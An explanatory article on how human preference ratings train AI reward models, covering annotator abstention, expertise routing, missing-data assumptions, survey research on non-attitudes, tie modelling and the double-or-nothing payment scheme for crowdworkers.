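# Abstention and expertise routing in human feedback pipelines

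## How human ratings train a model, and how an item goes unrated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. In the usual version for language models, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these judgements, fits a second model to predict them, and trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep learning with simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, and its three stages became the standard pipeline.

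Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Human judgement remains important where no such check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of writing an engaging story.

Annotators rate items, each of which is usually one prompt with two responses. A developer has to decide whether annotators may decline an item (abstention) and whether to send items to people with matching competence (expertise routing). These choices determine which items get rated and by whom. They matter most for specialist subjects, where many annotators cannot tell a good response from a bad one.

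### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt by quality. Each ranking yields many data points, from six pairwise comparisons for four responses to 36 for nine. The training set for this stage had about 33,000 prompts.

A reward model converts the comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Annotators never supply that number. They supply only winners and losers, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards:

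P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the odds are three to one, and the reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Rewards of 1.10 for A and 0 for B fit this as well as 5.10 and 4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, never its absolute level.

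Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With a reward difference of 1.10 (ln 3) in favour of A, each comparison that A wins adds 0.29 to the total and each one that B wins adds 1.39. If A wins three times in four, the average is 0.56, which is the lowest average any reward difference can give. A model that scored the two responses equally would average 0.69. An item without a rating adds no term to the total.

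In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can exploit errors in the scores. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it also leaves out unrated items.

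### One cardiology question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a patient with a mechanical heart valve can switch from warfarin to a newer blood thinner. One response approves the switch and the other warns against it. Both are fluent and confident, so a reader without medical training has little basis for choosing between them.

A question must first be selected as an item for rating, and most prompts never are. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information, which could remove a question full of patient details. Wang and colleagues stratified their sample of general and science prompts by topic and complexity, which can keep a rare subject that a plain random draw would miss.

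The platform then assigns each item to an annotator. If items go to whoever is free, a cardiology question will almost always reach someone who knows no cardiology. Wang and colleagues used separate pools of annotators and required a relevant degree for science items, software engineering experience for code and fluency for items in other languages. Even a specialist pool may include nobody who knows about heart valves, in which case a platform that requires matching expertise has no one to offer the question to.

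A project's rules determine what happens when an annotator can't judge an item. Christiano and colleagues let people prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them. An "equal" verdict counts as a rating and enters the loss as half a win for each side, but pairs that people could not compare never entered the database. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, which covers a muddled prompt but not a clear one that the annotator lacks the knowledge to assess. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a forced choice followed by a question about strength of preference, whose weakest option is "negligibly better/ unsure". An annotator who sees two equally good answers about warfarin and an annotator who understands neither would tick the same box. Contractors rating Google's Gemini who had no scientific background could skip a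 niche cardiology question until Google withdrew that option in December 2024, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published instead tell annotators to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and a flagged task gets no rating. Even a cardiologist would have to flag the warfarin question, so routing it to one would not get it rated.

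Researchers may also discard an item after annotators have rated it. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per item on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. They discarded an item if any annotator had marked both responses invalid. Otherwise they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and discarded the item if those were more than two points apart. Items whose average rounded to zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used in reward-model training.

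For example, a cardiology item that escaped the medical flag might get +3 from one cardiologist and −1, −1 and +1 from three generalists who are guessing. The rules keep the three closest ratings, which are the guesses, and discard the cardiologist's. The guesses average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the item never reaches the reward model. This kind of rule removes careless outliers, as intended, but it cannot distinguish them from a lone expert's rating.

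Other filters work on the responses or on the annotators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports removing pairs with similar responses before reward-model training. Such a filter might remove a pair of medical answers that differ only in the name of a drug, depending on how it measures similarity. Filtering can also change the labels on the items that remain. Working with two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

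Cardiology prompts can still appear in the final stage of training even if the item is lost. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels in that stage, where the reward model scores every response. If the reward model has seen no cardiology comparisons, it scores cardiology answers using what it learned from other subjects, perhaps favoring clear structure or a confident tone.

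### The probability that a rating exists

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, define the propensity as the probability that worker i labels item j. They note that the items people answer may depend on their knowledge and preferences and on the type and difficulty of the task. For annotation pipelines it helps to split the propensity in two:

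P(i's rating of j is observed) = P(j is assigned to i) × P(i rates j, once assigned)

The first factor is the assignment probability, which expertise routing changes, and the second is the response probability, which abstention changes. Survey research has long made the same split. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023), following work by Oh and Scheuren from 1983, treats survey respondents as selected twice, first by the statistician with known probabilities and then by their own unobserved probability of responding. Similarly, an annotation platform that logs its assignment rule knows the first factor exactly but has to estimate the second from behaviour. Filtering comes after both, since it deletes ratings that were already given.

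In a hypothetical pool of 100 annotators, two are cardiologists. Cardiologists rate 90% of the cardiology items they are offered, and the other annotators rate 20%. Random assignment offers each item to three annotators, while routing offers each cardiology item only to the two cardiologists.

| Rule | Average ratings from cardiologists | Average ratings from others | Items with no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
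| Random assignment, skipping allowed | 0.05 | 0.59 | 49% |
| Random assignment, forced ratings | 0.06 | 2.94 | 0% |
| Routing, skipping allowed | 1.80 | 0 | 1% |

A forced rating is one given when raters may not abstain. Forcing fills the dataset, but 98% of the ratings come from people who would mostly have preferred to skip. Allowing skips under random assignment leaves about half the items unrated. Routing items to raters with the relevant expertise greatly reduces both problems. However, with only two cardiologists, a cardiology item can get at most two ratings, so a project that requires three per item would have to discard those items or recruit another cardiologist.

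Letting raters skip items removes the guesses that forced ratings add, but it may leave whole subjects unrated. How far this distorts the reward model depends on how much the unrated items differ from the rated ones.

Guessed ratings also distort the reward model. Suppose 75% of the people who understand an item prefer A, and half of all its ratings are coin flips. The observed share for A falls to 62.5%, and the fitted reward difference drops from 1.10 to 0.51, so the reward model still ranks A first but by less than half the margin. Coin flips are the mild case, because they favour neither response. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in their two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. If generalists who are guessing tend to pick the longer answer, collecting more ratings will not average out the error, and the reward model will learn to favour longer answers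 in cardiology. Pressure to finish quickly may add to the problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored annotators will drift into random answers to save effort, although it presents this as a premise about human nature, not a measurement.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Why some ratings are missing determines whether the existing ones can stand in for them. Ratings are missing at random if their absence depends only on recorded facts. They are missing not at random if, even after accounting for those facts, their absence depends on what the ratings would have been.

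The term "missing at random" misleads many readers, since such data can be missing in an obvious pattern. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, use blood pressure in medical records as their example. Doctors measure it less often in young, healthy patients, whose blood pressure also tends to be lower, so the missing values are lower on average than the recorded ones. But if patients of the same age and heart health have similar blood pressure whether or not anyone measured it, the data are missing at random, and a statistician can adjust for the missing values. Body mass index is harder to handle because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and may decide to weigh them for that reason, so the value itself affects whether it gets recorded.

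Both situations can arise with the warfarin question. Suppose generalists skip cardiology items more often than cardiologists do, and the platform records each item's subject and each annotator's training. The skipped ratings are missing at random if they would have resembled the given ratings from annotators with the same training on the same kind of item. Now suppose annotators rate an item when one answer looks clearly better and skip it when the two look close. The skipped ratings would have been near-ties, which the platform can't identify from subject and training. These ratings are missing not at random, and the remaining ones make cardiology answers look further apart in quality than they are. Recommender systems have a similar problem because users choose which items to rate. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) concludes that ratings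 are missing not at random in most datasets from real systems.

No test on the collected ratings can show which case applies, because the test would need the missing values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth say researchers have to argue for the assumption from background knowledge. In an annotation project, that means knowing why people skip items.

### One typical annotator

The Bradley–Terry formula above has no variable for the rater, so a cardiologist's rating and a generalist's guess enter the loss with equal weight. Liu and colleagues note that the standard method assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) describe RLHF methods as treating all feedback as if it came from a single annotator.

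Real annotators often disagree. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four ratings each. It found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on roughly 39% of pairs, after excluding those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Some of this disagreement is error and some is taste, and a model of one typical annotator handles neither well. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example of differing taste, in which two people rate coffee at different temperatures and have strong but opposite preferences. A model fitted to their pooled ratings learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes.

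To account for differences in knowledge, several researchers have used another remedy, adding a rationality parameter to the formula that represents how reliably an annotator picks the response with the higher reward. Without an addition like this, the standard method cannot represent the benefit of expertise routing, because it assumes that every annotator answers from the same distribution. If that were true, sending the warfarin question to a cardiologist would gain nothing, and if a generalist skipped it for reasons unrelated to the answer, the developer would lose one data point.

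## What it means when an annotator declines an item

A skip button records only that the annotator gave no rating for the item. Annotators skip for several reasons, and the right next step depends on the reason.

| Reason for the skip | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The annotator lacks the knowledge to judge | Send the item to someone who has it |
| The annotator understands both responses and sees no difference in quality | Record a tie |
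| Each response is better in a different respect, and the annotator can't weigh one against the other | Ask for a separate rating on each quality, or drop the item |
| The prompt or the guidelines are unclear | Rewrite them and issue the item again |
| The annotator doesn't want to read the material | Offer the item to someone who is willing |
| The annotator wants to save effort | Reassign the item and check the annotator's other work |

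Annotators may need a formal way to opt out of disturbing material. Payment rules affect how often they skip items to save effort.

A generalist who skips a question about warfarin and a mechanical heart valve lacks the knowledge to judge the responses. The skip doesn't show which response is better, but a cardiologist could probably tell in a minute, so dropping the item would waste it. Recording a tie would be false when one of the responses is dangerous.

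Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example where expertise would not help. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Across ten reward models, the average difference in reward between the two responses was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between models. An annotator who declines to choose here understands the item, and a running coach would do no better, so the developer should record a tie.

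Ghafouri and colleagues describe a third case, in which a user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and homemade biscuits, and the chatbot replied with advice on planning a cookbook. One annotator scored this reply 100 once and 50 another time. The reply could count as anticipating the user's needs or as failing to follow instructions. Suppose an annotator has to compare it with a dull story that does what the user asked. If the guidelines don't specify which quality matters more, the next annotator will have the same trouble, so the developer should fix the guidelines before reassigning anything. If the guidelines are clear and the annotator still can't weigh the two responses, separate ratings for relevance and usefulness would preserve more information than a skip.

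A developer can infer some of the reasons annotators skip items from the pattern of skips. If generalists skip an item and specialists rate it, the generalists probably lacked the knowledge to judge it. If specialists skip it too, the responses may be equally good or the item may be faulty. An annotator who skips long items in every subject is probably saving effort. Separate buttons for each reason would give more direct evidence, although an annotator who is saving effort may press whichever button is most convenient.

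Published figures sometimes combine different reasons for declining an item. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset whose annotators could skip tasks they were unable to rate effectively, and could also mark both responses as invalid. Together, these options left under 10% of samples with fewer than three usable ratings. That figure combines annotators who judged both responses hopeless with annotators who skipped and may have formed no judgement.

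### Answers from people with no opinion

Some annotators who should decline answer anyway. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s and call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

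Converse found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the older answers should have been worse predictors. He concluded that the public was a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random, because random answers are no less alike after four years than after two. On this account, if 13 in 20 people take the same side twice, six have a fixed opinion and 14 are guessing, and seven of the guessers do so by luck.

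This two-group model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse had picked that question for the test because it was remote from most people's experience. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

To address the objection that the questions were badly written, Converse went back to the interviews and picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, so the wording worked for people who cared about it. By analogy, an item that gets random ratings from generalists may work well for specialists, in which case rewriting it would be the wrong remedy.

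*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) analyzed panel interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and rejected Converse's conclusion. It started from a different idea of an attitude, under which a person can hold an attitude and still give different answers from one interview to the next.

The dispute is hard to settle because repeated answers can show that a group's opinions are unstable, but can't easily show whether some people have no opinion or many people have a weak one. Suppose nobody guesses, but everyone leans towards one side and picks it 77% of the time. Two interviews will then agree about 13 times in 20 (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65), the same rate as before. A third interview doesn't help if the public leans equally in both directions, because under either account just under half of all people take the same side three times running.

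### Whether to offer "don't know"

Researchers can also let people say that they have no opinion. If many answers are guesses, this option should remove the guesses and improve the data. A rival theory predicts that people with real opinions will use the option to avoid the work of forming an answer, a behavior survey researchers call satisficing.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested the two theories with nine experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option attracted the least educated respondents most, and it also attracted those who put little effort into the survey. The education result fits both theories, since people with less schooling may know less about an issue or may find the questions more tiring. More decisively, leaving the option out did not make the answers worse. Offering it therefore reduced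 the number of answers without improving their quality, and many survey organisations stopped offering it.

Those interviews took place face to face or by telephone around 1990. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 4,810 Americans answered eight questions about policies such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. Only half of them saw a "don't know" option, but all were told beforehand that they could skip any question.

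People offered a "no opinion" option gave no opinion on 2,868 of 19,240 questions (15%), while people without it left 10 of 19,240 unanswered. Use of the option rose with the difficulty of the question, reaching 38.5% on the estate tax. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among those who did worst on a short political quiz, and by about 10 among those who did best.

The option also raised confidence among those who answered, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Some rise is almost inevitable when unsure people leave the sample, whatever their reason, so this result does little to show which theory is right. The balance of opinion is a better test. Forcing everyone to answer should push it towards 50–50 if the people who decline would otherwise guess, but should leave it unchanged if they decline only to save effort.

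Across the whole sample, offering a "don't know" option moved the balance of support by an average of one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Among the least informed respondents, however, the effect on some questions was large. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to answer, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. The best-informed respondents hardly moved on that question. On three of the eight questions, even the least informed showed no shift of the predicted kind.

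Specialist items resemble the estate tax question because most annotators know little about the subject. Abstention is therefore likely to help most on these items and to do more harm than good on everyday ones, where people can form an opinion if pressed. Respondents without a "don't know" option almost never skipped, which suggests that annotators may not use a general permission to skip that is mentioned once in the instructions. An explicit option beside the other answers would be safer. But neither experiment involved annotators, and people who rate items all day for pay may behave differently from survey respondents.

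HelpSteer2-Preference offers some evidence for requiring annotators to choose. Annotators first scored each response for helpfulness, then had to choose the better one, with no option for a tie. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined ratings still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tie option might have hidden those preferences. But some of those preferences may reflect the order in which people read the responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though they could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second responses.

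### Inconsistent ratings of chatbot responses

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the idea of non-attitudes to the ratings that train AI models. They distinguish four types of response from annotators:

- Non-attitudes come from people who have no preference and answer because the task demands it. Developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences are ones that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. They carry some information but shift with the wording, so developers should improve the question.
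- Measurement artifacts result from inattention or confusion about the task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preferences reflect what the annotator values, though they may be weak. These are suitable for training.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the replies, the researchers found 44 cases where the same person scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

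The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to all ratings. The classification also depends on their view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about such content, which is why they classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Their advice to exclude such ratings makes sense for scores out of 100, but in a comparison between two equally friendly greetings, the same lack of preference would be a tie worth recording.

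A second test compared seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In three of the pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the score differences on those pairs exceeded 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these scores as a constructed preference. They also note that annotators may lack the expertise to judge technical material about reactors, and in that case the annotator should have declined both prompts.

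The paper's best-known figures come from a different measure, also calculated on PluriHarms. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variation in the annotator's scores within the theme by the variation in random sets of that annotator's scores. Annotators with a high ratio counted as inconsistent.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. If both halves contribute equally, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents 13.2 as the shift that results from filtering. The 18.6% reversal rate mentioned earlier comes from simulated panels of five annotators, in which the majority decided whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. An appendix breaks the simulation down differently,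 reporting 17 flipped prompts for panels of only consistent annotators and 11 for panels of only inconsistent ones.

These results show that labels of harm depend heavily on who the annotators are. They are weaker evidence that the inconsistent annotators had no preferences, because the measure compares scores for different prompts. Someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt about self-harm, 50 to a worse one and 90 to the worst will show more variation within the theme than someone who gives 90 to all three. The first person may be paying closer attention to severity.

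An annotator with a real preference can still give contradictory answers to an identical item. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if an annotator prefers A with a probability of 75%, two independent ratings of the same pair will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this would be a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They worry that the standard model treats it the same way as a guess, or as a rating that depends on irrelevant wording.

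Repeating items can help a developer identify erratic annotators, but not those who are consistently wrong. A generalist who always picks the longer medical answer, for example, will pass every repeat test. To catch such annotators, the developer also needs an outside check on their knowledge.

The researchers recommend adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often annotators use it, and not penalising them for it. Heavy use on one item may indicate that the item is ambiguous or the criteria unclear. They also suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They did not test whether a "cannot judge" option improves ratings, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

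### Ties, and what happens when people must choose

Early work on learning from preferences, including the rules of Christiano and colleagues described above, separated ties from abstentions. The B-Pref benchmark (Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel, 2021) later built similar behaviour into programs that simulate annotators on robot-control tasks and have access to the true reward. The "equal" annotator reports a tie when two clips earn nearly the same reward, and the "skip" annotator declines when neither clip earns enough. No B-Pref annotator skips for lack of knowledge, so a method that handles B-Pref's skips may still fail when annotators skip cardiology items they don't understand.

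A tie and an abstention have different effects on the reward model. The standard Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which adds a number θ for how readily people declare ties. With d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B), the probabilities are:

P(A preferred) = σ(d − ln θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − ln θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

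If θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. If θ is 2 and the rewards are equal, a third of ratings will be ties.

Each tie now adds −ln P(tie) to the loss. With θ = 2, this term is 1.10 when the rewards are equal and 2.71 when they differ by 3. Training on ties therefore pulls the two rewards together, while abstentions add nothing to the loss. A developer should not record a generalist's skip on the warfarin question as a tie, because doing so would train the reward model to score the dangerous answer about as highly as the safe one.

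Now suppose that annotators must choose, and that they toss a coin whenever they see a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these ratings will learn a reward difference of

d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is too small. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the same result on average, because a coin flip also splits the ties equally. Christiano and colleagues counted ties this way, so their rule would also underestimate the size of the difference if people's ties follow this model. Discarding ties makes the learned difference too large, because only the clearer verdicts remain.

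The size of both errors depends on how common ties are. For a true reward difference of 1.10, the formulas give these values:

| | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that are ties | 26% | 56% |
| Learned difference, with ties in the model | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Learned difference, with ties forced or split | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Learned difference, with ties discarded | 1.44 | 1.79 |

The better response stays ahead in every case, but the size of its lead affects how much the language model changes in the final stage of training. The coin-flip assumption is also optimistic, since people who break ties may favor longer responses, as generalists may when they guess.

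Liu, Ge and Zhu found that language models fine-tuned with the tie formula consistently did better than those fine-tuned with the ordinary one. Other language models labelled the ties in that experiment, because datasets with human ties were scarce and new annotation was expensive. The result supports the mathematics but doesn't show that people declare ties the way the formula assumes.

### Abstention by the curator

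HelpSteer2-Preference shows how ties can disappear from a dataset in two steps. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder for differences. They then filtered the ratings using much the same rules as the later HelpSteer3-Preference project, described above. The limit on the spread of the three closest ratings removed 10% of tasks. The researchers also excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, reasoning that these preferences were uncertain and might add noise.

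Because the scale had no zero, the average of three ratings within two points of one another rounds to zero only when all three annotators marked a slight preference and split two to one. All three annotators rated these items, and the curators then in effect declined them on the annotators' behalf.

Agreement between annotators rose as a result. Weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, went from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after removing outlying ratings and tasks with widely spread ratings, and to 0.878 after removing zero averages. Rules that delete disagreements are bound to raise a measure of agreement, so the increase is poor evidence that the remaining ratings are more accurate.

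A two-to-one split could come from three annotators who saw almost no difference, in which case the item would need to be marked as a tie. The three may instead have lacked the knowledge to judge, and the item would need a specialist. Or they may have understood the item but weighed its qualities differently, and it would need clearer guidelines. The average is the same in each case. The annotators had also written a justification for each preference, which a curator could read before deciding whether to discard the item.

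## Paying annotators to skip only what they cannot judge

Payment rules affect whether an annotator guesses or skips. Suppose a platform pays 50 cents for each rated item and nothing for a skipped one. A generalist who receives the warfarin question earns 50 cents by picking a response at random and nothing by skipping it. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) argues that crowdsourcing usually works this way. People earn in proportion to how much they complete, so they answer questions they are unsure of.

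If a skip pays the same as a label, workers might skip everything, as *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out.

Paying for skips at a rate between zero and the full rate works better if the platform can check some of the answers. The platform mixes in gold questions, whose correct answers it already knows, and bases pay on those. With three gold questions and a maximum of $1, it might pay 33 cents for each right answer, 25 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. A skip then earns about three quarters as much as a right answer, so annotators can expect to earn more by answering than by skipping only if they think they have more than about a 75% chance of being right. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible because people earn the most by doing what its designer wants.

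The weakness of this rule is that it pays generously for no work. An annotator who skips every item earns 75 cents, and one who picks at random between two responses earns 50 cents on average. Adding more gold questions doesn't change either amount.

### The double-or-nothing mechanism

Shah and Zhou multiply the rewards instead of adding them. Let T be the confidence below which the platform prefers a skip, G the number of gold questions and M the maximum pay. Pay starts at M × T^G. Each gold question then multiplies it by 1/T if the annotator answers correctly, by 1 if they skip, and by 0 if they answer incorrectly.

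An annotator who answers with confidence p has a chance p of multiplying the pay by 1/T and a chance 1 − p of losing it all. On average, answering multiplies pay by p/T, while skipping multiplies it by 1. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than T. Annotators don't know which items are gold questions, so the same reasoning applies to every item. (Classifiers with a reject option follow a similar threshold rule.)

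With T = 3/4, three gold questions and a maximum of $1, pay starts at about 42 cents and rises by a third with each right answer:

| Result on the three gold questions | Double or nothing | Adding the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All right | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $0.75 | $0.92 |
| One right, two skipped | $0.56 | $0.83 |
| All skipped | $0.42 | $0.75 |
| Two right, one wrong | $0 | $0.67 |
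| Random choice on all three (average) | $0.13 | $0.50 |

When annotators choose between two responses, T must exceed 1/2, because someone who knows nothing still has a 50% chance of being right and would never gain by skipping at a lower threshold. The mechanism's name refers to the case of T = 1/2, where each right answer doubles the pay. That threshold suits questions with more than two options.

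### Why no other rule meets the conditions

Shah and Zhou start from a mild condition they call "no free lunch". If an annotator answers at least one gold question and gets every answered one wrong, the pay must be the minimum possible. The condition doesn't cover annotators who get some right and some wrong, but Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies it.

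The proof begins with an annotator whose confidence on one gold question is exactly T. Slightly more confidence should lead to an answer and slightly less to a skip, so at T the two choices must pay the same on average. With the results on the other gold questions held fixed, this means:

T × pay(right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skip)

If the minimum pay is zero, an annotator who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing, by the no-free-lunch condition. For any one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is then zero. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the payments for answering that question right and wrong, neither of which can be negative, so both must be zero. An annotator with one wrong answer, one right answer and the rest skipped therefore also earns nothing. Repeating this step for each remaining question shows that a single wrong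 answer always reduces pay to zero. For annotators with no wrong answers, the equation becomes T × pay(right) = pay(skip), so answering a question right instead of skipping it multiplies pay by 1/T.

No incentive-compatible rule can pay nothing to annotators who skip everything. Those who are unsure of every item must earn more by skipping than by guessing, and guessing cannot pay less than nothing. Shah and Zhou show that their mechanism pays people who skip everything, and those who guess at random, less than any other incentive-compatible rule does. The payment for skipping everything falls from 42 cents with three gold questions to 6 cents with ten.

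### Several levels of confidence

Shah and Zhou extend the mechanism to annotators who also report how sure they are. In one of their experiments, a right answer marked "absolutely sure" multiplied pay by 1.5 and a wrong one reduced it to zero. For answers marked "moderately sure", the multipliers were 1.4 and 0.5. An annotator maximizes expected pay by skipping below 56% confidence, choosing "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choosing "absolutely sure" above that. A version of the no-free-lunch condition that applies only to answers at the highest confidence level again leaves only one possible payment rule.

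These levels differ from the strength-of-preference scales common in RLHF, because an annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better or only suspect that it is much better.

### Experiments on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested their mechanisms on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk in 2013, using nine tasks with definite answers. In five, workers chose from a list of options. They looked for the Golden Gate Bridge in 21 photographs, named the breeds of 85 dogs, matched 126 flags to regions, identified textures in 24 images and said which offices, if any, 20 public figures had held. In the other four, they transcribed licence plates, two blurred texts and audio clips.

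For each task, 35 workers used a conventional interface that had no skip option and paid a fixed bonus for each gold question answered correctly. Another 35 could skip questions and received double-or-nothing bonuses, and a third group of 35 reported their confidence levels. There were 945 worker-task pairs in total. Payments were small. In the bridge task, every worker received 3 cents, and the double-or-nothing bonus started at 5.9 cents and could reach about 20 cents.

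Error rates among attempted questions were much lower in both new versions, and total spending was similar or lower in most tasks. Zhou's slides on *Double or Nothing* give figures for three tasks:

| Task | Share marked "I don't know" | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 20% | 75% |
| Dog breeds | 25% | 60% |
| Text transcription | 25% | 50% |

Accuracy on attempted questions should rise whenever people skip the hard ones, so a fairer test also accounts for the lost answers. For the multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers and took a majority vote on each question. The version that allowed skipping still produced fewer errors in most cases, often cutting them by half or more.

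These experiments don't isolate the effect of the payment rule. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS noted that the skip option and the payment rule had changed together, and thought the skip option was the more likely cause of the improvement. Shah and Zhou replied that they had compared fixed and multiplicative pay on the same interface in three further experiments with over 300 workers. The data differed significantly between the two payment rules each time (p < 0.01). This suggests that the payment rule matters, but it doesn't show that multiplying rewards works better than adding them.

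Another reviewer pointed out that all the workers had had at least 95% of their past work approved, so the experiments hardly tested the mechanism on the careless guessers it is meant to deter. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They do not expect moderate changes in the payments to alter the results much, because workers who see a payment rule only briefly, and with small sums at stake, can't be expected to follow it exactly.

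In their simulations with T = 0.75 and majority votes of five workers, skipping cut errors by 86% when workers either knew the answer for certain or were guessing at random, but by only 9% when confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Specialist items may resemble the first case if annotators know when they are guessing.

### Gold questions for preference data

Shah and Zhou's mechanism requires questions with exactly one correct answer, and many preference items have no such answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* examined four preference datasets and found that the choice was unclear for most items in three of them.

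Double-or-nothing pay would distort ratings on items that experts disagree about. Suppose cardiologists split 60–40 on which response is better, and the platform uses one cardiologist's verdict as the correct answer. Another cardiologist, even one with a firm opinion, has at most a 60% chance of matching it and should skip if the confidence threshold T is 3/4. If the platform uses the majority verdict instead, cardiologists in the minority earn more by reporting the majority's opinion than their own.

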